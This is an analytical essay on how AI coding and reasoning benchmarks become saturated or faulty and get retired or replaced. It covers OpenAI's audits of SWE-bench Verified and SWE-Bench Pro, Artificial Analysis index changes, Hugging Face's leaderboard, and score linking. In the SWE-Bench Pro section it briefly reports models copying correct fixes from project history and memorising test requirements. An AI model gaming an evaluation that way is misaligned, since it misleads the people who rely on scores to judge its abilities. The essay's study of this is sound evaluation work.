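On February 23, 2026, OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* why it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test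 that accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 audited problems, which o3 found hard. The audit didn't cover the other 362. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark. If every model failed all 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

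But models sometimes pass faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This is good evidence that they saw some of the material in training, but it doesn't show how many points each gained from this.

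Running the models more often can't remove this bias. Suppose a share f of the items is faulty, and a model passes a share a of the sound items and a share m of the faulty ones. Its expected score is

score = (1 − f) · a + f · m

Repeated runs estimate the sum more precisely but don't separate a from m. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that passes two percentage points more of the sound problems than another model leads it by about eight problems. The second model can cancel that lead if it has memorised the hidden requirements of eight more faulty problems, which would help it on every run. Adding problems from the same source wouldn't help either, because f and m would stay about the same. Memorised solutions can also raise a itself, by helping a model pass sound problems it couldn't otherwise solve.

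OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in programming. That conclusion is too strong as a general statement, but it is reasonable for the small gaps between leading models.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and CAIS moved its dashboard to it as developers switched. The day after OpenAI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random Pro tasks and urged readers not to switch. Many of the tests barely checked the relevant feature. One required incorrect behaviour because the benchmark's makers had copied the test from a version of the software that contained the bug.

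OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. Both counts leave out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

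The best score on Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, higher than would be possible if models could not pass broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but by the lower count of faults only 531 tasks were sound. Even if the model solved all of those, it must also have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of those were probably easy to pass, because OpenAI counted tasks as broken if their tests accepted incomplete fixes. Models may also have copied fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro in mid-June because some models copied the correct fix from the project's history.

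### Replacing the tests in an index

A composite index can retire a benchmark and continue under the same name. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from its main index, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. On June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated.

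Artificial Analysis's methodology page for version 5.0 now lists 14 legacy evaluations, including GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, MATH-500, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the full version of Humanity's Last Exam. The tests on this list weren't necessarily saturated. For example, the index still includes a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam.

Dropping a saturated test has little direct effect on the order of the leaders. GPQA Diamond had a weight of 6% in June, so a one-point gap between two models on that test separated their index scores by only 0.06 points. It also added little noise, since a score of 94% has a standard error of 1.7 points on the test and 0.1 on the index. A small, hard replacement separates models better but adds more noise. The current index gives a 10% weight to CritPt v2, a set of 40 science problems. For a model that scores 50% on it, the standard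 error of a single run is 7.9 points, or 0.8 on the index, and averaging five repeats reduces that only partly.

Replacing a faulty test can have a much larger effect. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, The Decoder reports. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. If the index weighted its three tests equally, as it does now, the 11-point rise means that Codex scored 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro.

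In June 2024 the company Hugging Face replaced every test on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached the human baseline on several tests, that some had trained on test data, and that some tests contained errors. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that the change moved some models by as many as 59 places. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its grader for the hard mathematics test was rejecting correct answers because of their formatting. It re-evaluated 3,751 submissions, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*.

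A month later, burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement in a post on the company's site and recommended a range of specialised leaderboards. One user complained that independent developers had lost the only place to compare their models, and said Hugging Face should have changed the tests every few months instead. Hugging Face now lists the project as archived, with more than 11,000 models evaluated.

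### Who should decide

Whoever chooses which tests count can influence the ranking. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, argue that AI companies have little incentive to retire tests that support claims about their own models, and that benchmark makers may want to protect their past work. They propose that government agencies, industry panels and public-interest groups publish lists of retired benchmarks. Each entry would include the reasons for retirement, guidance on reading old results and a way to appeal. In their main example, the EU's AI Office would keep such a list for safety-critical tests. They name seven grounds for retirement, including saturation, contamination and labelling errors, but set no thresholds, so two careful panels could reach opposite decisions about the same benchmark.

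Developers can also gain by retiring benchmarks they do badly on. Before OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on Artificial Analysis's version of it, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. That isn't evidence of a bad motive, since Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro, and a commenter on the LessWrong post who audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. But OpenAI chose to audit only the SWE-bench Verified problems that its own model had trouble with, and such a selection tends to catch tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient.

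Terminal-Bench has a milder version of this problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers whose models it ranks help fund its leaderboard runs. Work by the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs in version 2.1. Developers are most likely to notice faults in tasks that their own models fail, so even correct repairs may favour the developers that report the most faults. The maintainers publish how they handled each report, so rivals can object.

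A rule set in advance would leave less room for self-interest. Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to write their retirement criteria while designing the test, when nobody knows which developer the decision will favour. Such a rule needs a dependable way to tell when the leading models are tied, but their saturation index is too sensitive to its settings to provide one. A paired test of the leading models, with the number of runs and the threshold fixed beforehand, would be better. Faults like those in SWE-Bench Pro would still require judgement, because a rule about tied models doesn't detect them.

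### Comparing scores across versions

Every replacement breaks a series of scores. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. This gives publishers a reason to delay updates. Artificial Analysis held back updates during several major model launches to keep its index stable, then brought some forward in September because the leading models were improving so quickly.

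After a benchmark is replaced, the cleanest way to compare old and new models is to run the old ones on the new test, but that costs money and is impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model. The alternative is to link the tests statistically through models that have scores on both, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does across many benchmarks.

The six models in the Terminal-Bench table show how precisely a simple formula can link scores on the two versions. A straight line fitted to the logits of both sets of scores allows for one test being harder and separating models more sharply than the other. The line predicts five of the six scores on version 3.0 to within about 1.5 points, but it predicts 21.1% for Grok 4.5, which actually scored 17.8%. An error of three points hardly matters for tracking progress over several years, but it matters for ranking, because Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra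 and Grok 4.5 are all within 3.3 points of each other on the new version. Errors for models outside the table would probably be larger, since the line was fitted to the same six scores that it predicts.

Linking also assumes that both tests measure the same ability, but version 3.0 covers a wider range of work by design. If models had memorised part of the old test, the link would carry that advantage over to the new scale.

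### What a saturated test can still do

A saturated test is poor at detecting improvement but good at detecting decline. On 500 items, a fall from 99% to 97% is 2.3 standard errors, while a fall from 50% to 48% is 0.6. A developer can therefore use an old benchmark to check that a new model hasn't lost an ability. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results, although the test no longer counts towards the index.

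Old tests can also reveal rare failures. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) mentions a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong, though people get it wrong too. Epoch AI suspects that such slips matter little in practice, because models may catch them during a longer task. That is less reassuring where nobody checks the answer. Strict removal rules can discard tasks that would reveal these failures. If six models each pass a task 99% of the time, there is a 74% chance that all six will pass it five times out of five, and Terminal-Bench's rule would then count it as saturated.

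Saturation may also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that scores near the ceiling of a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argued in a podcast that a benchmark is useful even if it is saturated on the day of its release, because it puts a number on what had been only an impression of progress. Both arguments support keeping a saturated test and its results available, but they don't justify continuing to rank the leading models by it.

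### Whether replacements last

Some replacement benchmarks have lasted. Burnham gives the example of GPQA, which experts wrote and checked at considerable expense in late 2023. When Hugging Face adopted it in 2024, most models scored close to random guessing, and in Burnham's view it did not become saturated until about two years after it was written.

More recent replacements have lasted less time. Since May 2026, Artificial Analysis's coding index has used SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and two versions of FrontierCode in turn for the same part of the score. Its command-line part has used four versions of Terminal-Bench. Saturation did not cause all of these changes, but a developer tracking its position would have had to start again several times. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, said in the same podcast that many early tasks for MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing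 programs, were saturated before its release. Burnham's answer to this risk is to publish a small set of hard tasks first and expand it only if models still struggle.

Epoch AI argued in a May article that the usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark no longer works. The recipe was text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that take an expert at most several hours, and that experts do better than models. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features. A test could use images, for instance. Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears, and the best model scored around 40%. Other tests could set much longer projects, have people judge the results as they judge each other's work, or pose problems no human has solved.

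These changes make a low ceiling less likely, but they can also make scores noisier. Long tasks cost more to write and run, so benchmarks tend to have fewer of them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and when each model is run once, a lead smaller than six tasks, or nine percentage points, cannot be statistically significant. Human judges add further error because they disagree with one another. Epoch AI acknowledges that unsolved problems may not suit a simple accuracy score. A hard test can also end in a near tie. When Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out, the top two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored 34.4% and 33.8%, a gap of less than half a task.
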